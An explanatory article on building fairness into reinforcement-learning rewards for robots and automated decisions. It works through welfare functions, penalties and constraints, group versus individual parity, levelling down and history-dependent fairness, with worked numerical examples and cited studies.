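# Human judgment in reward design for robots and automated decisions, and whether it makes them fairer

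## Reward functions, human judgment and the meanings of fairness

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect the highest numerical score it can. Engineers use it for robots, traffic lights, recommendation sites and computer networks, and researchers have tried it on hiring and vaccine distribution. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for each situation and action. Training pushes the agent only towards what the rule scores highly, so the people who shape the rule also decide, intentionally or not, whose interests count. Some of them pick a formula and a weight. Others collect ratings, labels, comparisons or votes, or write down priorities in plain language. Whether these methods make a robot or an automated decision fairer depends on what "fairer" means, and researchers use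 the word in at least four ways.

### A robot with parts to hand out

Claure, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, describe a factory robot that delivers parts to two workers assembling an engine. One worker is experienced and fast, the other inexperienced and slow. The robot is the agent. Its state is the situation at a given moment (which parts are waiting, who is free), its actions are to give the next part to one worker or the other, and its policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Suppose the engineers set the reward at 1 when a worker fits a part in time and at 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

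return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Some invented numbers make the trouble visible. Say the faster worker fits 90 of every 100 parts in time and the slower worker 60. If the faster worker gets a share x of the parts, the robot can expect 90x + 60(1 − x) = 60 + 30x fitted parts per hundred. That is a straight line rising in x, so the best share is x = 1 and the slower worker gets nothing. The size of the gap makes no difference: success rates of 61 and 60 would lead to the same split. (A faster worker who tires or falls behind would change the sum, but the slower worker would then get only the overflow.)

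The robot has to learn these success rates. If handing over a part changes only the robot's information, this is a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it must discover. A standard method, the upper confidence bound algorithm, scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Claure and colleagues use, the bonus is 2√(ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the robot has tried that arm. The slower worker gets some early parts because of this bonus. Claure and colleagues observe that once the bonus shrinks as the robot gathers evidence, the algorithm hardly uses the weaker arm again. Their performance bound without a fairness constraint implies that the weaker arm gets at most roughly 16 ln T / Δ² turns, where Δ is the gap in success rates. With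 a gap of 0.3, that is about 2,500 parts in a million.

Researchers usually measure a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than it would by always choosing the best arm. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) point out that a solution can have the best possible regret and still have an unacceptable record on fairness.

Rewarding performance alone does not always work against the weaker party. Gajane and colleagues also describe a study of 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm, in which an upper confidence bound algorithm chose whom to interview. It more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected and also raised the quality of the selected group, while conventional supervised learning picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The result seems to differ from the factory's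 because the disadvantaged group was losing for a different reason. The algorithm's bonus for uncertainty helps people whom the firm has overlooked for lack of data, but it gives no lasting help to a worker who really is slower, since more data only confirms the gap.

If the slower worker, a newcomer, improves with practice, today's choice changes tomorrow's situation. The problem becomes a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the newcomer would fit every part in time after practising on 20. Compared with using the experienced worker, the robot loses 0.3 of a fitted part on each practice turn and gains 0.1 on every turn afterwards. Training the newcomer therefore increases the total discounted reward only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.986. At 0.99 the robot trains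 the newcomer and then gives the experienced worker no parts, while at 0.95 it never trains the newcomer. The reward doesn't include the workers' shares in either case, so the discount factor, which engineers may well choose for technical reasons, determines who gets work.

### Four things that "fair" can mean

The same hundred parts allow several splits that someone might defend:

| Rule | Parts to faster / slower worker | Parts fitted by each | Total fitted |
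|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output | 100 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 |
| In proportion to skill | 60 / 40 | 54 / 24 | 78 |
| Equal parts | 50 / 50 | 45 / 30 | 75 |
| Equal finished work | 40 / 60 | 36 / 36 | 72 |

These are rules about fair shares of outcomes, the meaning of fairness that fits the robot most directly. Social scientists divide such rules into equality, equity (shares in proportion to what each person puts in) and need. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found this division in some of the studies they reviewed. The table adds a complication, because an equal split of parts is an unequal split of finished work, so someone has to decide which outcome counts. Summing everyone's rewards doesn't answer that question. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, start from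 the problem that a policy trained on the sum can reach a high total and still divide it inequitably. Their remedy is a welfare function, a formula that turns several people's outcomes into one score and can give extra weight to the worst off.

Group parity is equality of some quantity between groups of people, such as men and women. One common form is statistical parity, in which the people who receive a decision have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, turn this into a signal for a learning agent. For hiring, the signal is −|P(hired | man) − P(hired | woman)|, which is zero at exact parity and negative otherwise. An agent can compute this without knowing who would have done the job well. A related condition, equal opportunity, compares hiring rates among qualified applicants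 only. A firm lacks some of the data for this because it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Statistical parity also has a well-known loophole: a firm can meet it by hiring women carelessly and later cite their results as grounds for hiring men.

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed instead that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. This requires a measure of how alike two people are for the task at hand, which Dwork and colleagues call hypothetical. In practice a person has to supply the measure, so the mathematical condition depends on a human judgment about which differences are relevant. In the factory, the rule would protect two equally skilled newcomers from unequal treatment, but it gives little guidance on how far a fast worker's share may exceed a slow one's. Group parity does not guarantee this kind of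 fairness. A robot could split parts evenly between older and younger workers and still favour one of two equally skilled workers within each age group. In simulated hiring and fraud detection, Cimpean and colleagues likewise found that group and individual fairness did not necessarily imply each other.

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a system is. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, and the wording matters. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), for example, has separate items for whether a robot was fair with respect to each teammate's strengths, with respect to their preferences, and overall. People also care about more than how work is divided, including whether the process was consistent, whether anyone explained it and whether they could contest it. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that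 a system may therefore meet its technical criteria and still seem unjust to the people it affects. Their framework is at an early theoretical stage, and its claim that people judge mainly by their own idea of how a system works is still a hypothesis.

Experiments show that people's judgments of fairness depend on what they are told. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), Tong, Jung and colleagues asked 85 participants to rate imaginary cancer-prediction models for two racial groups. Two of the models were equally accurate for both groups, one at the level of the better-served group and the other at the average. A third kept each group at the accuracy reached by a model trained on that group alone. Participants preferred equal results when those separate accuracies were equal or not shown, but when the accuracies differed, they tended to rate the model that preserved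 the difference as fairer. This seems to conflict with an earlier American experiment. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause found in 2019 that demographic parity, another name for statistical parity, came closest to people's idea of fairness in predicting crime and skin cancer. The conflict may be smaller than it appears, since participants in the 2026 study also favoured equality until they saw a reason for a gap.

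Both findings come from narrow samples. Tong and colleagues recruited through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in the United States alone. The studies also differed widely in how they defined and measured fairness.

### From a merit rule to the missing judges

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, began the study of fairness for agents whose choices change their own future circumstances. In their example, a firm deciding which applicants to pursue gains an immediate reward by hiring from a familiar pool, while hiring more widely may reduce its reward now but build a stronger pool later. A fairness rule based on immediate rewards would forbid hiring more widely, so they defined fairness by long-term value. Q*(s, a) is the return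 an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Whenever Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), the agent must choose a with at least as high a probability as a′. This condition must hold, with high probability, in every round, including while the agent is still learning, because rejections during training still affect applicants.

Jabbari and colleagues call this condition "weakly meritocratic", meaning that an agent may never favour a worse option but does not have to favour a better one. In the factory table, with fitted parts as the reward, only the last row fails the condition, because it gives the slower worker more parts. Giving the slower worker no parts passes. They acknowledged such limits, describing the condition as necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

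The condition also makes learning slow. The proof uses a chain of n states in which one action moves the agent a step forward and every other action sends it back to the start. Only the last state can have a different reward. Until the agent gets there, it has no evidence that any action is better than another, so the condition forces it to choose at random. With k actions, it needs on the order of kⁿ steps to reach the end, which is about a million for two actions and 20 states. The growth remains exponential even if the condition tolerates small differences in the choice probabilities. Tolerating small differences in the value of the actions reduces the number of steps to a polynomial in the number of states, but it still grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), which increases as the agent looks further ahead.

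The definition takes the reward as given. Merit means long-term value to the firm, and applicants and employees have no say in what the firm values. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with the same title as the 2016 paper, Reuel and Ma (2024) found many definitions of fairness and little agreement. Some of the definitions are incompatible. Most came from work on a single application, such as wireless networks, and researchers often chose among them arbitrarily. Reuel and Ma called for fairness throughout an agent's operation, since most work checks it only at the end. They also called for methods that let users state their own expectations in place of the designer's.

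Reuel and Ma's sharpest criticism concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, best known from language models, people judge outputs, and their judgments train a reward model to predict how people would score behaviour. Those predictions then serve as the reward. Reuel and Ma identify three understudied questions: whether the people giving feedback represent a broad range of backgrounds and ethical views, how to combine their differing preferences fairly, and how to make the resulting system pursue a fairness objective alongside its main task. Two years later, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still lists fairness among the open problems and warns that pooling everyone's preferences into one reward can systematically favour majority groups.

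Fairness research on robots was even further behind. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) described fairness as little explored in robot learning, although a robot can wrong people in ways a credit score cannot, such as by ignoring their personal space. One of the few exceptions in Reuel and Ma's survey measures whether an assistance robot responds less readily to people from sensitive groups, or keeps an uncomfortable or risky distance from them.

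### What to ask of a study

Studies that bring human judgment into a reward differ so much in method that their headline results are hard to compare. Four questions help:

1. Who judged?
2. What did the judgment change in the reward?
3. Who measured fairness, and how?
4. Does any comparison separate the effect of human judgment from the effect of adding a fairness term of any kind?

A judge is a person whose ratings, labels, comparisons or votes shape the reward. The judge may be an engineer, a stranger paid online or someone the system affects. Many experiments instead use a simulated judge, a program that produces feedback from a formula. The choice of judge can determine the result. Tong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the decisions favoured them, so the fast worker and the slow worker would probably train a robot to behave differently.

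A study can also consult people without using their judgment in the reward. When Claure and colleagues tested their algorithm with human players, the researchers set each player's minimum share and the players rated it afterwards. The ratings are evidence of perceived fairness, but they don't show what the players would have chosen. A different problem arises when the same formula is both the reward and the measure of fairness. A better score then shows that training worked, but showing that people were treated more fairly requires a measure separate from the reward.

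The fourth question is the easiest for study designs to miss. Suppose the factory asks its workers what split they consider fair, builds their answer into the reward and finds the new robot fairer than the one that maximised output. The reward now has a fairness term and the workers supplied it, so either change could explain the improvement. Comparing this robot with one whose fairness term an engineer picked without asking anybody, perhaps an equal split, would separate the two. If the workers rate the engineer's robot just as highly, asking them made no difference to how fair they found the result.

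## Formulas that put fairness into a reward

An engineer can add fairness to the factory robot's objective without asking either worker. The three common ways are to subtract a penalty for inequality from the reward, to replace the sum of people's returns with a welfare function, and to keep the reward but forbid policies that break a fairness constraint. Each way requires someone to choose a formula and at least one number, and those choices determine how much the better off give up for the worse off.

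Suppose policy A gives two people returns of 10 and 2, and policy B gives them 6 and 5. An agent trained to maximize the sum learns A, because 12 is more than 11. Subtracting half the gap between the two returns from the sum favors B, by 10.5 to 8. A welfare function that counts the worse-off person's return in full and the better-off person's at half also favors B, by 8 to 7. A constraint that nobody may receive less than 4 rules out A.

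### What the main formulas favour

The welfare function in this example is a generalized Gini function, which economists first devised to measure income inequality. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on it. The function sorts the returns from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and adds them up with falling weights:

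W(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Each weight belongs to a place in the ranking, not to a particular person. With weights 1 and ½, A scores 2 + 5 = 7 and B scores 5 + 3 = 8. If the second weight rises above ¾, A wins again. As the weights become more equal, the function gets closer to an ordinary average.

Moving all the weight to the worst-off person gives max-min, W(u) = min(u₁, …, uₙ). Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, outline the philosopher John Rawls's argument for it, which is that people who had to agree on a rule without knowing who they would be would accept being worst off only if every other rule would have left them even worse off. Rawls meant this argument only for a society's institutions. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) illustrates how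 drastic max-min can be: it ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), however many people would get the 100. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

α-fairness makes the strength of the priority adjustable:

W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

At α = 0 this is the sum, and as α grows without limit it approaches max-min. At α = 1 it ranks policies in the same order as the product of everyone's returns, which economists call Nash welfare. According to Chen and Hooker, a small gain for person i offsets a loss (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times as large for a richer person j. Under policy A, where one person has five times as much as the other, a small gain for the poorer person therefore offsets a loss to the richer person that is 5 times as large at α = 1 and 25 times as large at α = 2.

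In the factory, where the workers fit 90% and 60% of their parts in time, α-fairness divides the parts between the faster and slower worker in the ratio 1.5^((1−α)/α). Changing α is enough to switch between four principles. Close to α = 0, the faster worker gets almost all the parts, which gives the highest output. At α = ½ the split is 60/40, in proportion to skill. At α = 1 each worker gets the same number of parts, and for very large α the split approaches 40/60, where both finish the same amount of work.

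The coefficient of variation is a measure of inequality only. It divides the spread of the returns by their mean ū:

cv = √( Σ (uᵢ − ū)² / ((n − 1) ū²) )

Reuel and Ma describe multi-agent systems that add a fairness penalty to each agent's reward, usually approximated by (uᵢ − ū)²/ū². An agent loses as much for being above the mean, ū, as for being equally far below it.

The table adds a policy C, which gives each person 2.

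| Formula | A: (10, 2) | B: (6, 5) | C: (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Generalized Gini, weights 1 and ½ | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Max-min | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Nash welfare (product) | 20 | 30 | 4 |
| Coefficient of variation (lower is more equal) | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0 |

Non-linear welfare functions also make training harder. A sum can be split across time steps, but a non-linear welfare function has to score total returns, because a robot that serves two workers in turn treats them equally overall even though one of them gets nothing at each step. The 2020 paper by Siddique and colleagues shows that the best policy may then have to randomise. With discounted returns, a policy that is best from the starting state can also stop being best from a later one, so the standard method of working backwards from the end fails. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective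 Reinforcement Learning*, proved that even coming close to the highest expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general, although their learning algorithm beat weighted sums in experiments.

### The judgments inside a formula

Most of this work relies on three principles. Efficiency means that a policy ranks higher if it gives somebody more and nobody less. Impartiality means that swapping two people's returns leaves the score unchanged. The transfer principle, which economists call the Pigou-Dalton principle, means that moving some return from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between them. For example, (8, 4) scores higher than (10, 2).

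The generalized Gini function satisfies all three, and so does α-fairness for any finite α above zero. The sum satisfies efficiency and impartiality, but transfers between people don't change it. Max-min fails strict efficiency because it gives A and C the same score, although A gives one person 8 more and the other no less. The coefficient of variation fails strict efficiency badly and ranks C first.

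Each principle, however appealing, depends on a judgment about the case at hand. Impartiality suits the factory only if the two workers have equal claims. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes theories of justice that start from equal shares and allow departures that result from people's own responsible choices. Under these theories, it matters whether the slower worker is new or isn't trying. The two returns that a formula takes as input don't show which is true, or whether the procedure was fair.

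The transfer principle requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, which means deciding what to count and on what scale. Nash welfare avoids part of this decision, because multiplying one person's returns by a constant never changes how it ranks the options. In the factory the product is 90x × 60(1 − x), so the success rates don't affect the best split, and the workers get equal shares of the parts whatever their skills. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends Nash welfare for its attractive axioms. Chen and Hooker object that the axiom that makes scale irrelevant arguably rules out the comparisons that a judgment of fairness needs. They also note that the formula, as originally used in bargaining theory, multiplies gains over a fallback position, so an unfair fallback can produce an unfair result. If the faster worker could count on 30 fitted parts without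 an agreement and the slower worker on none, the faster worker's share would rise from 50% to 67%.

A reward that leaves fairness out still involves a choice about it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that maximising an unweighted average is in effect a statement about how value should be distributed. In the factory, it means that a fitted part counts the same whoever fits it.

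In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) trade off return against fairness by multiplying total return by 1 − β and a fairness measure by β. They apply the result to an already trained agent's estimates of long-term value. Chen and Hooker object that nobody can say what a given weight means in such mixtures, particularly when fairness and return have different units. For instance, if λ times the coefficient of variation is subtracted from the sum, B scores higher than A once λ exceeds about 1.23. If the returns were in dollars and someone recorded them in cents, the threshold would rise to about 123, even though the two people would receive the same amounts.

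*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) converts α-fairness scores back into units of ordinary reward. At α = 1, the converted score is the geometric mean, which is 4.5 for A and 5.5 for B. Someone still has to choose α and the weight, and some researchers ask the public what these values should be.

### Penalties and constraints

In the factory, a penalty on the gap in finished work can't reliably produce an even split of the parts. If the faster worker gets a share x of at least 0.4, the total finished work is 60 + 30x and the gap is 150x − 60. Subtracting λ times the gap from the total gives a score that changes with x at the rate 30 − 150λ. When λ is below 0.2, the robot gives all the parts to the faster worker. When λ is above 0.2, it gives that worker 40% of them, which equalises finished work. At exactly 0.2, those two splits and every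 split between them score the same.

The generalized Gini function jumps in the same way, because with two people it amounts to the sum minus a multiple of the gap. With weights of 1 and 0.6, the robot equalises finished work, but with weights of 1 and 0.7 it leaves the slower worker with nothing, even though the worse-off worker still gets the larger weight. An engineer who wants an even split could instead cap the gap at 15 fitted parts. A robot that maximises output under that cap divides the parts 50/50.

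Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for using constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable. They prove that in some problems no fixed penalty gives the constrained solution, because every weight leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or is stricter than the limit requires and does much worse on the main objective. Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error. When they replicated an earlier experiment, they needed seven full training runs to find a penalty that removed half of a neural network's parameters. A constrained method can reach that target in one run.

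They also argue that a stated limit improves accountability because outsiders can check and contest it, and loosening it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties may suit softer preferences, and that a system can satisfy a constraint on its training data but break it on new data.

The usual way to enforce a constraint is to adjust the penalty weight automatically during training, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it while the policy is within the limit. In the factory, the weight would hover around 0.2 and the robot would switch between the two extreme splits. If the robot gave everything to the faster worker a sixth of the time, the average split would be 50/50 and the average gap would be 15.

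Designers who use constraints must still choose what to limit. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) caps the difference between groups' returns, while *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (2022) requires parity in the decisions at every time step. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) sets a minimum for every group's average reward. In its test environment, the policy with the highest total reward stays with one group indefinitely. When the minimum was 0.04, all groups reached it after a few rounds of training. Higher minimums lowered the total reward until every group received the same amount.

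### When groups have different base rates

Definitions of group parity can conflict with one another even when everyone agrees that groups deserve equal treatment. Cimpean and colleagues simulate credit card fraud on two continents where 44% and 73% of transactions are fraudulent. (They also put fraud at about 10% of all transactions, which is hard to square with those rates, so the numbers serve here only as an illustration.) Suppose a detector works equally well on both continents, catching 80% of fraud and wrongly flagging 20% of genuine transactions:

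| Per 1,000 transactions | Continent A | Continent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 440 | 730 |
| Fraudulent and flagged | 352 | 584 |
| Genuine but flagged | 112 | 54 |
| All flagged | 464 | 638 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 76% | 92% |

Fraudsters are equally likely to be caught on either continent, and honest customers are equally likely to be flagged by mistake. But the detector violates statistical parity, because it flags 46% of transactions on one continent and 64% on the other. It also violates predictive parity, which requires a flag to be equally reliable for both groups. A quarter of the flags on continent A are mistakes, and a customer there could fairly complain about that.

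The conflict follows from arithmetic. If p is a group's fraud rate, t the share of fraud that the detector catches and f the share of genuine transactions that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). If t and f are above zero and equal across groups, this share must be higher where p is higher. A perfect detector, with f = 0, would avoid that conflict but still flag 440 transactions on continent A and 730 on continent B. Flagging 585 on each would mean wrongly flagging 145 genuine transactions on continent A and missing 145 frauds on continent B.

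A well-known dispute over an American risk-scoring product called COMPAS has the same form. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, describe how the news organisation ProPublica called it unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because its predictions were equally reliable for both. Chen and colleagues try to resolve the dispute by working out which kind of parity would follow from maximising α-fairness. In their model, larger values of α raise the selection rate of the disadvantaged group, sometimes well past parity. In a mortgage example, where a third of that group would be worse off with a loan because they might default and face eviction, the rate levels off near two thirds. Statistical parity is optimal only for particular values of α, if at all.

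This has the advantage of counting what a decision does to people, which parity measures ignore. It doesn't end the dispute, though, since both sides would have to agree on α and on how much each person gains or loses from selection, which Chen and colleagues assume.

### Group and individual fairness in simulation

FAReL, a framework by Cimpean and colleagues, trains a single network to produce many policies that balance performance and fairness differently. The people responsible are meant to choose among these policies, so the trade-off is not fixed in advance. In the experiments, the researchers set the objectives and used data from simulators.

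In the hiring scenario, the agent builds a team of 100 from an applicant pool that resembles the Belgian population, and earns more reward for hires who improve the team's skills. In the fraud scenario, it handles a week of card transactions and decides when to require extra authentication, which stops fraudsters but can annoy honest customers. The fairness scores are 0 at best and add up over as many as 1,000 decisions.

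One hiring policy trained only for statistical parity achieved a nearly perfect −0.35 on that measure but scored −144 on individual fairness. It balanced men and women but treated similar applicants differently. A fraud policy trained for individual fairness had the reverse problem, scoring −9 on statistical parity but −261 on equal opportunity, which here compares the share of fraud caught on each continent.

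Even two measures of individual fairness gave conflicting results. One compares the agent's probabilities of hiring across all pairs of applicants, and the other compares each decision with those for the five most similar applicants. Hiring policies trained on the second measure scored between −0.2 and −3 on it, but worse than −100 on the first. A designer who wants to "treat similar people similarly" therefore has to choose whether to compare decisions or probabilities, as well as define who is similar.

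Cimpean and colleagues report only a minor loss of performance, but their hiring results show a large one. An agent trained on performance alone scored 46.5. In the main experiments, which combined performance with one group measure and one individual measure, the listed policies scored 17 to 49 lower, so the best lost more than a third of that performance and the worst lost all of it. The same learning method came within 5 of the maximum when performance was its only objective.

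Fairness may not fully explain the shortfall in performance. Any list of possible trade-offs should include a policy with near-maximum performance, and the absence of one suggests that the method handles several objectives poorly. For fraud, the listed policies fell 82 to 327 short of a maximum of 906, but policies trained by the same method on performance alone also fell 176 to 212 short, so the comparison does not reliably measure how much performance is lost to fairness.

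### Satisfying a formula without being fair

Policy C has the best coefficient of variation in the table, and an agent can turn A into C by taking 8 from the better-off person and giving it to nobody. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) describes an extreme case in which no patient receives a kidney and the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0, meaning perfect equality.

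Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain how developers can cause it unintentionally. In their example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can change some uncertain predictions for Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers. If they also require equal detection rates, the way to close the remaining gap with the least loss of accuracy is to change uncertain predictions for white patients from high to low risk. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits from this second change.

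Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap between groups closed partly because results for the better-off group got worse. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group. Developers can easily miss this because fairness reports tend to give only the difference between groups. These systems make one-off predictions, but a reinforcement learning agent has the same incentive whenever its reward penalizes a gap that it can close by making the better-off group worse off.

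The efficiency principle removes the incentive to make one person worse off when nobody benefits. A generalized Gini function with positive weights, or α-fairness with a finite α, always gives a lower score when this happens. Max-min never rewards it but doesn't always penalize it. If the reward for two people is the sum of their returns minus λ times the gap between them, destroying one unit of the better-off person's return lowers the sum by 1 and the penalty by λ, so the score rises when λ is above 1.

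A cap on the gap also permits levelling down, where the better off are made worse off to close the gap, since two people with nothing satisfy the cap. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose floors instead, such as a minimum detection rate for every group, because levelling down doesn't help meet a floor. In the factory, no floor above 36 fitted parts each is achievable, so whoever sets the floor has to know what the robot can deliver.

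These safeguards protect only the quantity the formula counts. Cimpean and colleagues warn that good individual fairness scores in the fraud scenario may be misleading, because an agent that ignores most transactions treats nearly everyone alike. Similarly, a robot that must hand out equal numbers of parts could give the slower worker all of theirs in the last hour of the shift, and a welfare function based on the number of parts each worker received would still score this as perfectly equal.

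## Fairness that depends on history and chance

Some ideas of fairness concern the order of events and others concern luck, and a standard reward function handles both badly. For example, a score that uses only the day's totals, or only the present moment, cannot distinguish a robot that hands out parts to workers in turn from one that leaves the slower worker's whole share to the last hour.

### Whose turn is it?

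In a Markov decision process, the reward does not depend on earlier states or actions. The factory robot's state includes only which parts are waiting and which workers are free. So when both workers are free, the reward for giving a part to the faster worker is the same whether that worker got all of the last ten parts or none.

A policy that depends only on this state can't take turns either, because it must use the same probabilities every time the state comes up. It can get closest to an equal split by choosing at random, but after 100 parts the two workers' totals would still differ by about 8 on average.

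Engineers can fix this by adding a memory to the state. If the state includes which worker got the last part, the reward can favour alternation and the gap never exceeds one part. If a worker is sometimes busy, the state needs to include the running difference between the totals, which has 201 possible values over 100 parts. Storing both totals takes 5,151 combinations. Each kind of memory multiplies the number of situations the robot has to learn about, and *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) notes that the computation needed to solve a Markov decision process rises steeply with the number of states.

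### Scoring a whole history

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) call fairness non-Markovian when it depends on the history of states and actions. In their example, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then does the same for country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. The totals are the same, but under the first plan country B waits two months for its first dose. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID vaccines, aimed for countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

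Alamdari and colleagues build a fairness score from three choices. A status function turns the history so far into one number per person or country, such as doses received. An aggregation function combines these numbers into a score. A filter determines when the score counts, which may be only at the end ("long-term" fairness), at regular intervals ("periodic"), at every step ("anytime") or at particular events, such as each millionth delivery ("bounded").

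In the vaccine example, the filter determines whether the two plans score the same. Suppose the score is the number of doses, in thousands, that the worse-off country has received so far. Both plans score 40 at the end. If the scores at the four month-ends are added up, the first plan gets 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 and the second gets 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100.

This monthly score doesn't record which country was behind. If country B went first with the next batch, the score would count a second bad stretch, though some people would say that the two cancel out. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also describe a measure that adds up how far each party has been above or below the average over time, so that a later advantage can offset an earlier disadvantage. People have to judge in each case whether it should, since extra doses next year don't help those who fell ill while waiting.

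They also prove that a finite memory can replace the full history exactly when the status function has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states can work out the current value by reading the history. A total that may grow without limit doesn't meet these conditions. In practice most processes end, so engineers can store the totals anyway.

The larger state slows learning because the agent meets each combination of situation and memory less often. FairQCM, the algorithm that Alamdari and colleagues propose, makes up for this by also learning from each step as if the memory had been different. Say the workers have received 5 and 3 parts, and the robot gives the next part to the slower one. The physical events would have been the same if the totals had been 6 and 3. The program contains the rules for updating the memory and for computing the reward from it,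 so it can calculate the reward for that case and learn from it too. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the simplest version converges to the best policy under standard conditions, provided that the fairness score is a discounted sum of scores for single moments.

One test of FairQCM simulates lending. Two applicants from each of two groups apply for loans over 40 steps, and the bank makes one loan at a time. Members of group A start with a 50% chance of repaying and members of group B with 90%. Each repayment raises the borrower's chance by 10 percentage points and each default lowers it by 10, within limits of 20% and 90%. The reward at each step is the negative of the gap between the two groups' loan totals so far, with heavy penalties for missing a 10% profit margin or lending to someone who hasn't applied. FairQCM scored better than three other ways of handling memory, and all four met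 the profit target.

The loan gap was both the reward and the measure of success, so the test gives little evidence of whether the applicants were better off. After one default, a member of group A has a 40% chance of repaying the next loan. Another default is more likely than a repayment, so equal lending may leave some of these borrowers steadily worse off.

### Discounting the past

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, object that exact totals keep growing for as long as the system runs. They propose a memory that fades:

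memory now = γₚ × previous memory + latest gain

The past-discount factor γₚ lies between 0 and 1 and is separate from the γ in the return, which discounts the future. At γₚ = 1 the memory is an exact total, and at γₚ = 0 it covers only the present step. A gain loses half its weight in about 7 steps at γₚ = 0.9 and in about 69 steps at γₚ = 0.99.

Kumar and Yeoh prove that if nobody gains more than 1 per step, the memory never exceeds 1/(1 − γₚ), which is 10 for γₚ = 0.9. An exact total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps. For two people and whole-number totals, keeping exact totals means roughly a hundred million possible combinations instead of roughly a hundred.

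They also argue that exact recall can be unfair. In their example, Alice is alone for ten steps, gaining one unit at each, and then Bob joins. With exact recall, a rule that favours whoever has less gives Bob everything for the next ten steps. With γₚ = 0.9, Alice's remembered total is 6.5 when Bob arrives and keeps shrinking, so Bob overtakes her after five steps.

Whether that is fairer depends on why Bob was absent. If he has just joined the firm, even five steps may be generous, but if a manager wrongly kept him off the line, discounting cancels half of what he is owed. Kumar and Yeoh accept that exact recall suits areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting past disparities matters. They cite psychological research suggesting that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily, but they didn't ask anyone how quickly past allocations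 should lose weight.

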